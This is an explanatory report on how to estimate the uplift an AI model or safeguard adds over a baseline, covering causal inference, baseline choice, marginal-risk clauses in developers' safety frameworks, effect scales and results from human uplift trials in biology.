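# Estimating how much an AI model or safety measure adds over a baseline

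## What does it mean for a model or a safeguard to add something?

Uplift is the outcome with an AI model or safety measure in place, minus the outcome the same people or systems would have had without it. The outcome may be a test score, the time a programmer needs for a task, or the share of harmful requests that a chatbot answers. Researchers usually estimate uplift by experiment, giving some people access to a model and withholding it from others. In AI policy, such experiments are called human uplift studies.

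Developers and governments use these estimates to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to put around it. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists who had run or were running such studies. Of the 16 studies discussed, six concerned biology or biological risk, and seven examined at least in part whether a language model could help an attacker. The interviewers warn that a poor study may create false confidence in a model or burden a developer with unnecessary obligations.

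The word "uplift" suggests improvement, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the neutral term "treatment effect" instead. It also notes that organisations use "uplift" inconsistently. The UK's AI Safety Institute has applied it to the help that bad actors might get from a model, while OpenAI has applied it to the change in performance from one model version to the next. In the rest of this report, uplift can be positive, zero or negative.

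### Two possible outcomes for each person

Statisticians define an effect by supposing that each person has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave a standard account of this idea, which he credited to the statistician Donald Rubin. Write Y<sub>t</sub>(u) for the outcome of person u under the treatment and Y<sub>c</sub>(u) for the outcome of the same person under the alternative. The effect of the treatment on that person is

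Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u)

and nobody can ever observe both terms. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In his example a pupil spends fourth grade either on a new arithmetic course or on the standard one. Whichever course the pupil takes, the score from the other course never comes into existence. That missing outcome is the counterfactual.

The definition also makes every effect relative to some alternative. For example, an AI assistant's effect could be a student's score with the assistant minus the same student's score with a search engine. Replacing the search engine with a human tutor defines a different effect, even though the assistant has not changed.

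Holland described two ways around the problem. The first relies on conditions staying the same. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on concludes that the switch lit it, because the lamp was off a moment ago and there is no reason to think it would have lit by itself. Software fits this case better than people do, because an evaluator can send a prompt to a model with a safety filter on, then send it again with the filter off, and the first run need not affect the second. Most models choose their words partly at random, so the evaluator still has to average over many runs. The method fails if the provider changes the model between runs, which does happen. One specialist whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed during a cybersecurity study that what was nominally the same model had begun to refuse far more requests.

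A student who has worked out a laboratory protocol with an assistant's help cannot then work it out afresh without that help. In studies of people, researchers therefore mostly use Holland's second way, which compares group averages instead of measuring the effect on each individual. One group receives the treatment and another does not. The accuracy of the result depends on how closely the second group's outcomes match what the first group's would have been without the treatment.

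### What a raw difference contains

Suppose that employees who choose to use an AI assistant score 70 on average in a test of their work, and that employees who do not use it score 50. The raw difference is 20 points. Suppose further, although no one in the firm could know it, that the users would have scored 62 without the assistant. Subtracting that 62 and adding it back splits the gap in two:

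raw difference = (users with AI − users without AI) + (users without AI − non-users without AI)

20 = (70 − 62) + (62 − 50) = 8 + 12

The first part, 8 points, is the uplift for the people who used the assistant. The other 12 points are a prior difference: the users were better at the work to begin with. This split is arithmetic, so it holds for any two groups, whatever the tool does and however its effects vary from person to person. But the arithmetic doesn't tell us that the users would have averaged 62 without help. If they would have averaged 75, the same two averages of 70 and 50 would mean that the assistant lowered their average by 5 points.

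Confounding means mistaking such a difference between groups for an effect of the intervention. The difference can be larger than the effect itself. The lecture slides *Potential Outcomes and Causal Inference* give an example of four workers who would each earn $10,000 more after job training. The two who enrol already earned more than the other two, and after training they earn $30,000 more, so two thirds of the apparent benefit existed before the training.

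It can also reverse the sign. The chapter *Potential Outcomes Causal Model* in *Causal Inference: The Mixtape* describes ten hypothetical cancer patients and a doctor who knows how long each would live after surgery or chemotherapy and picks the better treatment for each. The five surgery patients live 7 years on average and the five chemotherapy patients 7.4, which makes surgery look slightly harmful. But the surgery patients would have lived only 2.6 years on average with chemotherapy, so surgery gave them 4.4 more years. The comparison hides this benefit because, if both groups had received chemotherapy, the surgery patients would have lived 4.8 years less than the others, and 4.4 − 4.8 = −0.4.

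The chapter's main formula has a third term because it is written in terms of the average effect on all ten patients, which is only 0.6 years. The chemotherapy patients would have lost 3.2 years by having surgery, so the benefit to the five surgery patients overstates the average benefit for all ten. Similarly, the 8 points above apply only to the employees who chose the assistant. Colleagues who didn't use it might have gained more or less from it.

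With AI tools, the bias could go in either direction. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that early adopters tend to be more skilled or more motivated than other people. This makes the tool look better than it is. In a firm where struggling employees are the first to use the assistant, the tool would look worse than it is. Comparisons of safeguards can be biased in the same way. If a developer puts its strictest filters on its most dangerous model, a simple comparison across models may show more harmful output from the models with more filtering.

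### Random assignment, and what luck leaves behind

Random assignment deals with the prior difference because nobody chooses who gets the assistant. If a coin toss decides, an employee who would have scored 80 unaided is as likely to land in one group as in the other, and so is one who would have scored 30. Averaged over all possible assignments, the two groups would have done equally well without the assistant, so the second part of the raw difference averages zero and what remains is the effect. Researchers value random assignment because this works even for traits that nobody measured or thought of.

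Random assignment recovers the true effect only on average. Causal Inference: The Mixtape simulates splitting the same ten patients at random into two groups of five, 10,000 times over, and the raw difference averages 0.59 years, close to the true 0.6. A researcher, however, gets only one of the 252 possible splits, and on the chapter's figures the raw difference across them ranges from 1.8 years against surgery to 3.0 years in its favour. The all-knowing doctor's misleading division is one of the 252, so random assignment could also produce it.

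Larger groups make bad luck of this size rare. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Suppose a trial of that median size has 55 people in each group, and individual scores typically lie about 20 points from the mean (a standard deviation of 20). If the AI group comes out 8 points ahead, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 15.5 points. If the trial were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. With 1,000 people in each group and the same 8-point lead, the interval narrows to roughly 6 to 10 points.

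An interval that includes zero does not show that the tool has no effect. If the interval runs from −2 to 14, a useless tool fits the data about as poorly as a very useful one.

The interval accounts only for error due to chance. Suppose the researcher skips the coin toss and compares 1,000 employees who chose the assistant with 1,000 who did not. The gap of 20 points then has an interval of about 18 to 22, which looks precise but is far from the true effect of 8. More data would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Assigning people by coin toss also doesn't protect a trial from what happens afterwards. If the weakest members of the comparison group drop out, the group's average score will rise, and the tool's uplift will look smaller than it is.

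### The offer, the use, and the people who matter

A researcher can randomise who gets access to an AI model but cannot easily make people use it, so there are two effects to estimate. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being offered the model, averaged over everyone in the group that had access, including those who never used it. The complier average causal effect is the effect of using the model on people who used it because they were offered access.

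Suppose 60% of the people with access use the assistant, using it adds 8 points, and nobody in the comparison group can get it. Offering access then raises the group's average by 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 points. The analyst divides 4.8 by 0.6 to recover the 8-point effect of use. If 20% of the comparison group find a similar tool on their own, the difference in use shrinks to 40 percentage points and the effect of the offer to 3.2 points. This is a concern in AI trials. One interviewee of Paskov and colleagues remarked that patients in a drug trial who do not receive the drug probably cannot get it elsewhere, whereas members of an internet-only group can open a chatbot in another tab.

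The division assumes that the offer of access changes scores only through use. That assumption fails if people try harder because they know they have an AI assistant. The analyst should not compare users with non-users within the group that had access, because the users chose themselves and the comparison would again include the 12 points of prior difference.

Which effect to estimate depends on the decision. An employer considering licences for all staff needs to know the effect of offering the tool, because some of the staff will also ignore it. A government worried about a determined attacker cares more about the effect of using the model, since that attacker is very likely to use it.

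Even the effect of use is an average, which may not match the effect on any one person. Holland granted that a state education director choosing a reading programme for every first grader would want the average. But when we are interested in one particular unit, he wrote, the average may be irrelevant, "no matter how carefully we estimate it". If a model does nothing for 95 people in 100 and adds 40 points for the other five, its average uplift is 2 points, which seems negligible. But if those five are the trained chemists in the sample, the average is the wrong number to use for a decision about chemical weapons.

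Researchers can look for such variation by estimating the effect separately in each subgroup, though testing whether two subgroups differ takes about four times the sample needed for the main effect, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. Studying the people of most concern is harder. Paskov and colleagues note that real attackers are not available for recruitment, so researchers study students or professionals, whose motives and constraints are different. The effect also depends on skill with AI. One interviewee, from an AI company, expected little uplift for a complete novice and possibly a good deal for the same person after six months of learning to use the tools. Random assignment doesn't solve these problems, because it balances the groups within the sample but doesn't change who is in the sample.

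### Three meanings of "baseline"

Writers on AI evaluation use "baseline" to mean at least three things. Paskov and colleagues distinguish them in a footnote, and the terms below follow their distinction. The examples come from an imaginary trial of an AI assistant for chemistry students.

| Term from here on | Meaning | In the imaginary trial |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The reference point against which someone states the uplift | "What students can do with internet search alone" |
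| Control condition | What the comparison group in a particular study actually receives | A laptop with a search engine that puts AI-written summaries above its results |
| Starting level | A group's score before the intervention | 45 points on a test on the first morning |

Confusing the starting score with the comparison group's score changes the estimate of uplift. Suppose coin tosses decide which students get the assistant, both groups start at 45, and the group with the assistant finishes at 70. Those students gained 25 points. But the comparison group practised the same tasks for the same number of days and finished at 62, so the estimated uplift is 8 points. A score from before the intervention cannot replace a comparison group, because people also improve for other reasons.

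The 8 points are uplift over the control condition, which included AI summaries. A report that gives them as uplift over "internet search alone" uses a baseline that the trial never tested, and uplift over a search engine without AI might well be larger. Such mismatches are hard to avoid now that ordinary software includes AI features. Another interviewee gave the example of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The programmers who adopted it already had editors that completed their code, so a study of Copilot measures what it adds to those tools. Similarly, marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond the risk already present at a stated baseline, has no definite size until someone specifies that baseline.

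## Compared with what should the addition be measured?

The choice of baseline can make the same model look dangerous, harmless or protective. Suppose novices complete a harmful laboratory task 20% of the time when using a new AI model with its safeguards on. The table gives invented success rates for similar novices under six other conditions.

| Baseline | Success at the baseline | Uplift of the new model |
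|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | +15 points |
| Internet search | 7% | +13 points |
| Best model that anyone can download | 16% | +4 points |
| The developer's previous model | 17% | +3 points |
| A competitor's model | 22% | −2 points |
| The same model without safeguards | 35% | −15 points |

All six differences are arithmetically right. Which one matters depends on what someone is about to decide.

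### The decision behind each baseline

A comparison with a world without AI suits decisions about AI as a whole, such as how much a government should spend on defending hospitals against AI-assisted cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines baseline risk as the risk without language models, and estimates it largely from how often such events happened in the past. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) similarly estimates the risk of scenarios such as a ransomware attack on a small firm, first as if attackers made no significant use of AI, then as if every attacker in the scenario used it fully. The difference between the two estimates probably overstates what AI adds today, since many attackers use it only a little. The method also works only for dangers that existed before AI. People could not lose control of an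 AI system in a world without one, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* treats such scenarios as having no baseline.

In a workplace, "no AI" usually means the way people do the job now. An insurer that wants a model to take over claims handling should compare it with the current process, mistakes included. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody may know how accurate the current process is, because outcomes arrive late or because everyone has long assumed it is safe. The paper proposes ways to compare a model with the current process without knowing the correct answers.

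Internet search is the usual baseline in studies of biological, chemical and cyber risk, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Comparing a model with internet search helps a developer decide whether the model offers the public something dangerous that they could not already find, and therefore whether it needs special safeguards. Amazon's framework of February 2025 based its thresholds on whether a model gives material uplift beyond public research or existing tools such as internet search, as quoted in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025).

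A developer deciding whether to publish a new model needs to know what people can already get. If attackers can download a model that takes them to 16%, publishing the new one adds 4 points, however much better it is than a search engine. Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, includes open-weight models in this comparison. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

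Comparing a new model with the developer's previous one helps in deciding whether the earlier safety work still covers it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, requires it to publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed. A small increase in capability over the previous model can justify relying on the old analysis, but only if that analysis was sound.

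The most disputed baseline is a competitor's model, which a developer uses when asking whether its own safeguards still protect anyone, given that attackers can use the other model instead.

The last row of the table compares the same model with and without safeguards, so the 15-point reduction is the effect of the safeguards and helps in deciding whether they are worth using. The 35% also matters if the developer plans to release the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that malicious users can train the safeguards out of an open-weight model and pass the altered copy on. For those users the uplift over no AI is 30 points, and the 15-point uplift measured with safeguards on would understate it. Running and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced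 attackers to be the main concern at the frontier.

### The case for marginal risk

A chatbot that explains how to write a convincing fraudulent e-mail may help a criminal, but so may a book on salesmanship. If the criminal would have done just as well with the book, restricting the chatbot would not prevent the fraud. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues on these grounds that the misuse of open-weight models should be judged by marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of existing technology.

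*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. The analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk without open models, examines the existing defences, gathers evidence of the marginal risk, assesses how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. For fraudulent e-mails, the analyst would have to find out how many recipients already fall for messages written by people, and how many messages the mail filters stop. If the filters mostly detect suspicious senders, better wording won't get many more messages through, and the marginal risk could be low even for a model that writes very persuasively.

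Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research could not adequately establish the marginal risk of open models. This lack of evidence doesn't show that the risk is small. The group also found that studies disagreed partly because they covered different steps of the analysis under different assumptions.

An addition over a baseline is also easier to measure than absolute risk. As Williams and colleagues note, catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so their absolute probability is very hard to estimate. A trial can show that a model raises success on a laboratory task by 3 points even though nobody knows how likely a biological attack is next year. Regulators in other fields use similar comparisons, such as the principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

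*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for dangers that AI creates. Even for cyberattacks, it describes the right baseline as unclear. The baseline could exclude current AI systems, include all of them, or include only competitors' systems.

### A baseline that moves with each release

Suppose that novices start with a 5% chance of success, and that a regulator allows any model that adds no more than 4 percentage points to the current success rate. Five models come out in turn, and each adds 3 points over the last. All five pass, and the success rate reaches 5 + 5 × 3 = 20%. If the regulator had measured every model against the original 5%, the second model would have failed, because it brings the total addition to 6 points.

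*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* identifies this problem in AI developers' policies. It contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. With a post-AI baseline, every model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. If the five models in the example came from five different companies, no company would have recorded an increase of more than 3 points.

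Fixing the baseline also has a drawback. When the fifth model comes up for approval, the fourth is already public. Blocking the fifth would keep success at 17% instead of 20%, a difference of 3 points, so a report of 15 points would exaggerate the effect of the decision. But if 17% is already too high, blocking the fifth model wouldn't lower it. The regulator would have to withdraw older models or strengthen other defences, such as controls on laboratory supplies. It therefore needs both the 3-point and 15-point figures, and a limit on the total risk as well as on each model's addition. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which kind of baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

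Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Each release therefore permanently raises the post-AI baseline for the next. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* rejects any policy that would make open-weight releases depend on comparison with earlier ones, calling it a slippery slope.

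The comparison can also go out of date after release. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor AI risk continuously, stresses that a model's risk may change with the data, computing power or conditions of deployment. A model that added 3 points at release may add more a year later, once users have retrained it or connected it to better tools.

### Baselines and competitors in developers' frameworks

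Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six of the frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Four of these frameworks show how differently companies use the idea.

Anthropic's position has changed most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. By version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own addition to the risk would be small. Anthropic (2026) calls version 3.0, from February 2026, a comprehensive rewrite. The policy now separates the company's own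 plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company declines to follow unilaterally.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen.

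Version 3.4, effective in July 2026, uses more than one baseline. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers models that could stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. As an example of what "otherwise" means, a footnote gives a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023, a baseline that stays fixed as new models come out. Anthropic's regular risk reports must also analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the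 report.

The competitor comparison can also make Anthropic's rules stricter. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to delaying development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". To adjust its safeguards in response to a rival, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other developer has released such a system without comparable safeguards, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards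 more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unsafe release raises the risk in the world and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach. The requirement to be more protective than the other developer keeps OpenAI from being the least careful, but the framework still permits it to lower its own safeguards when a rival's are weak, provided the other conditions hold.

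Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 stated that whether the company adopted its protocols would depend partly on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Version 3.0, of September 2025, dropped that statement. It still allowed the company to reduce the security around a model that is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. This makes sense where the risk is theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is not much better than one anyone can download. Google DeepMind also argued that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all the relevant developers adopt them. Williams and colleagues read the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as permitting companies to consider open models when they set security measures, but find it unclear whether companies may also do so when they set measures against misuse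 and accidents.

Meta's framework of February 2025 set the hardest test for calling a model dangerous. A model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, the test could let two equally capable models from two companies both escape the threshold, because an attacker denied one could use the other. In the framework, Meta doesn't explain how it would apply the test in such a case. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law, in which a man has worked in five asbestos mines and exposure in any two would have caused his illness. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have fallen ill without the exposure at that mine, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

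### Does lowering safeguards leave the total unchanged?

Anthropic's old clause and OpenAI's current one both assume that a developer can sometimes relax its safeguards without adding much to the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could verify this. It would have to measure a rival's capabilities, when companies already struggle to measure their own, and judge safeguards that the rival may keep secret. A company under commercial pressure is likely to err in its own favour on both.

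Even if it gets both right, the total harm from deliberate misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the weaker model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using two models together. An attacker who knows only the famous chatbot may not look for an obscure one with fewer restrictions. For accidents, such as bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people exposed, so a second careless company adds to the harm by exposing its own users.

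In an example from Williams and colleagues, one risky model carries a 1% chance of disaster from loss of control, and a second could double it. If each model independently carries a 1% chance, the total is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, so the second adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as if its developer had no risky competitor.

The discount becomes large only when the total risk is already very high. *Marginal risk is BS*, a LessWrong forum post, attacks marginal risk as an excuse for building dangerous systems. A commenter replied that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. The poster disagreed, giving the example of three developers with independent risks of 80% each. The total risk is then 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, compared with 1 − 0.2² = 96% without the third developer. So a company with an 80% chance of causing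 a disaster could report a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points, about 1/31 of the total.

That figure is correct for a company that can only decide whether to stop on its own. A government able to stop all three should care about the 99.2%. Anthropic's collective action argument is strongest for the lone company, which is why Anthropic calls for regulation in its policy. But relying on the argument can help create the situation it describes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and likewise concluded that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively.

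### The thing being added needs a definition too

A model runs inside software called a harness, which presents the task, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of the earlier work the model can see. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the capabilities of leading systems depend on things like prompting and connected tools. For example, a new model might score 60% on a test with the standard harness that an evaluator uses for every model, and 95% with a harness that its developer designed.

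The 35 points between these scores are uplift from the harness. If an older model scores 30% on the standard harness, the new model's uplift on the same harness is 30 points. Comparing the older model's 30% with the new model's 95% would give 65 points and credit the new model with an improvement that came partly from the harness.

The standard harness gives the fairer comparison between models. A company buying a finished product would care more about the product's score with its own software. For a safety decision, the evaluator should assume that attackers will use the best software they can find, and should test the older model with equally good software. Otherwise the measured difference will include the effect of the extra effort that went into setting up the new model. Anyone reporting uplift should therefore specify the model version, its harness and tools, and whether its safeguards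 were on, for both sides of the comparison.

### What "without AI" can mean now

It is hard to be as precise about the condition without the model. Ordinary software may contain AI, as the chemistry students' search engine did, so participants in a trial that removes only the chatbot may still have some AI help even if they all follow the rules.

A researcher could come closest to a literal "no AI" baseline by switching off every AI feature, or by giving participants an archive of web pages and no live search. But few people work that way any more. An employer deciding whether to pay for an assistant would learn little from this comparison, because the staff will keep their search engine and word processor either way. The right baseline for that decision is the ordinary software with its AI features left on.

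Suppose novices succeed 7% of the time with a search engine that has no AI, 11% with one that writes AI summaries, and 20% with the new model. The uplift over "internet search" is either 13 or 9 percentage points, depending on which search engine is the baseline. If the search engine improves over the next year and novices using it succeed 18% of the time, a new trial would find an uplift of only 2 points for the same model. The baseline would still be called "internet search" even though it had changed, just as "the previous model" refers to a different model after each release. If the same company supplies both the chatbot and the search engine's AI, it would also be comparing its product partly with itself.

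A fixed date avoids some of this, but "pre-AI" is an imprecise name for 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic's footnote explicitly allows the best AI models of the time. A baseline of 2023 technology therefore measures what has been added since then and excludes any contribution from earlier models.

A baseline without AI also gets harder to recreate with time. Researchers can run an old model or block a website, but their participants will have used newer tools for years, and may have learned from them or lost skills they no longer use. Historical records avoid that problem, but attackers from before the spread of chatbots also faced older defences. For a trial in 2026, the most useful description of "without AI" is a list of the comparison group's tools, their versions and the AI features left on.

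## Should uplift be stated as a difference, a ratio or odds?

Researchers who agree on the baseline can still report very different figures for the same result. Suppose 5% of the control group completes a task, and 17% of the group with an AI model does. One researcher may report an uplift of 12 percentage points, another that the model makes success 3.4 times as likely, and a third that it multiplies the odds of success by 3.9. All three are correct, but readers easily confuse the last two, and none of the figures alone gives the original rates.

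### Three scales

Write p<sub>0</sub> for the success rate in the control group (the control rate) and p<sub>1</sub> for the success rate with the model. Then

difference = p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>

risk ratio = p<sub>1</sub> ÷ p<sub>0</sub>

odds ratio = [p<sub>1</sub> ÷ (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)] ÷ [p<sub>0</sub> ÷ (1 − p<sub>0</sub>)]

The name "risk ratio" comes from medicine, where the outcome is often a disease, but statisticians use it for successes too. Odds are the number of successes per failure. A success rate of 5% means 5 successes for every 95 failures, so the odds are about 0.053. At 17%, the odds are 17 ÷ 83, or about 0.205, which is 3.9 times as high.

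| Success rate | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% → 17% | 12 points | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 60% → 72% | 12 points | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 60% → 90% | 30 points | 1.5 | 6.0 |

The first two rows show the same gain in points with very different ratios. If the first row describes a chatbot for novices and the last row a chatbot for trained technicians, the technicians' chatbot has the larger difference and odds ratio, while the novices' chatbot has the larger risk ratio, so which one adds more depends on the scale. The scales can disagree only when the control rates differ, because at the same control rate the chatbot with the higher success rate has the larger uplift on every scale. The choice of scale therefore matters most when someone compares results across tasks, populations or studies.

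When both rates are low, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio because nearly everyone fails, so successes per failure are almost the same as successes per person. At higher rates the two ratios differ more. Reading the 6.0 in the last row as a risk ratio would imply that 360% of the technicians succeed, which is impossible.

The risk ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts successes or failures. Suppose a new filter cuts the share of harmful requests that a chatbot answers from 2% to 1%. The risk ratio is 0.5 for harmful answers but 1.01 for refusals, which rise from 98% to 99%. The difference is 1 percentage point either way, and the odds ratio is about 0.5 for harmful answers and its reciprocal, about 2, for refusals.

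Even "percent" can be ambiguous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example of a company accepting a "0.01% increase" in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon. If the risk was 1% before, an increase of 0.01 percentage points brings it to 1.01%. An increase of 0.01% of the existing risk is a hundred times smaller and brings it to 1.0001%. The paper probably means percentage points, the unit it uses in its sample threshold for cybercrime.

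### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who could use several language models with novices limited to the internet. They write in the abstract that the novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). In the results section, they call this an odds-ratio interval and report accuracy of about 5% without the models and over 17% with them.

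These accuracies fit an odds ratio. Multiplying the odds at 5% by 4.16 gives an accuracy of 18%, whereas multiplying 5% itself by 4.16 gives 21%. If 4.16 were a risk ratio, an accuracy of 17% to 18% with the models would imply a control rate of 4.1% to 4.3%, which most people would round to 4%. The ratio of the two accuracies, which is what "times as accurate" ordinarily means, is about 3.5. If the control rate is 5%, the interval corresponds to a gain of roughly 7 to 22 percentage points.

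The mistake is small here because both rates are low, but it would be larger for a group that does better unaided. For people who answer 20% of the questions correctly without help, a risk ratio of 4.16 would mean 83% correct with the same help, while an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean only 51%.

Odds ratios are common in such studies because logistic regression, a standard method for right-or-wrong outcomes, works with odds. They also confuse readers because the odds ratio for a whole test can be lower than the ratio for every kind of question in it. Suppose a test has equal numbers of hard and easy questions, and a model raises accuracy from 10% to 50% on the hard ones and from 50% to 90% on the easy ones. The odds ratio is 9 for each kind, but overall accuracy rises from 30% to 70%, which gives an odds ratio of only 5.4. A regression that accounts for question difficulty would give 9, and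 a calculation from the overall rates would give 5.4. Both are correct. The difference in accuracy is 40 percentage points for the hard questions, the easy questions and the whole test.

The separate tasks in the trial also show how the scale affects a ranking.

| Task in the trial by Zhang and colleagues | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology protocols | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
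| Practical questions about human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| Coding task on gene fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |

The virology questions have the smallest difference and the largest ratio. In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues call the pathogen questions the most extreme case, with about a fourfold increase, although both other tasks have higher ratios.

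### Floors and ceilings

When almost nobody in the control group succeeds, the risk ratio depends on a few people's results. Suppose 1 of 100 people succeeds in the control group and 6 of 100 succeed with the model. The ratio is 6, with a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.7 to 49. One more success in the control group would have lowered the ratio to 3, and one fewer would have left it undefined, because the control group's success rate would be zero. The difference would have changed only from 5 percentage points to 4 or 6.

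Some analysts handle a zero count by adding half a success and half a failure to each group. The ratio then depends heavily on the size of that correction. With 5 successes in 100 against none in 100, adding a half gives a ratio of 11, and adding a tenth gives 51.

A task can also be too hard for both groups. On another coding task in the novice trial, nobody scored, so the difference was zero and the ratio was undefined. That doesn't show the models were useless, because the task could not measure help that fell short of solving it. The trial was also small, with about 15 people on each coding task. If a model gave each of eight people a 30% chance of success, all eight would fail about 6% of the time.

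A group that starts near the maximum score has little room to improve. Students who start at 95 out of 100 can gain at most 5 points. If weaker students start at 45 and gain 15, the tool may have helped them more, or the test may have been too easy to measure how much it helped the stronger students. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports this problem with most public multiple-choice tests used to assess biological risk. Models mostly scored below human experts on these tests in early 2023 and have since rapidly approached perfect scores. A much better model may now score only a point higher on such a test.

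Researchers may also leave less room for improvement by helping all participants. For one long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the published paper on which the task was based. The paper supplied much of what a model might have found, and they think providing it reduced the possible uplift. The internet-only group scored 58% and the group with models scored 53%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This was not strictly a ceiling effect, because 58% is far from the maximum score.

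Ratios have a ceiling too. If the control rate is 60%, the risk ratio cannot exceed 1.67, because the success rate with the model cannot exceed 100%. A danger threshold set at a ratio of 3 therefore cannot be met once the control rate passes 33%. Better search engines also make such a threshold harder to reach by raising the control rate, even if people with the new model succeed nearly every time.

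### Factors and thresholds in system cards

Developers publish system cards with new models, describing what the models can do and how they performed in safety tests. Few developers have reported trials with people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial, with groups of 8 to 10 people, for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Anthropic's later cards state uplift and its thresholds in several ways.

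The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview uses an absolute threshold. Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked it for 18 critical failures, each of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the group with the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 failures, or 10% of the total, but that group averaged 4.3.

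The card shows the control group's average in a chart but doesn't state an uplift factor. An unofficial summary, jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives that average as 11.6, though its figure for an older model differs slightly from the card's. If 11.6 is about right, the model reduced critical failures by 7.3 out of 18, or 41 percentage points. The control group had 2.7 times as many critical failures, and the group with the model passed 2.1 times as many checks per protocol. The control group had only six people, so any of these figures could be well off.

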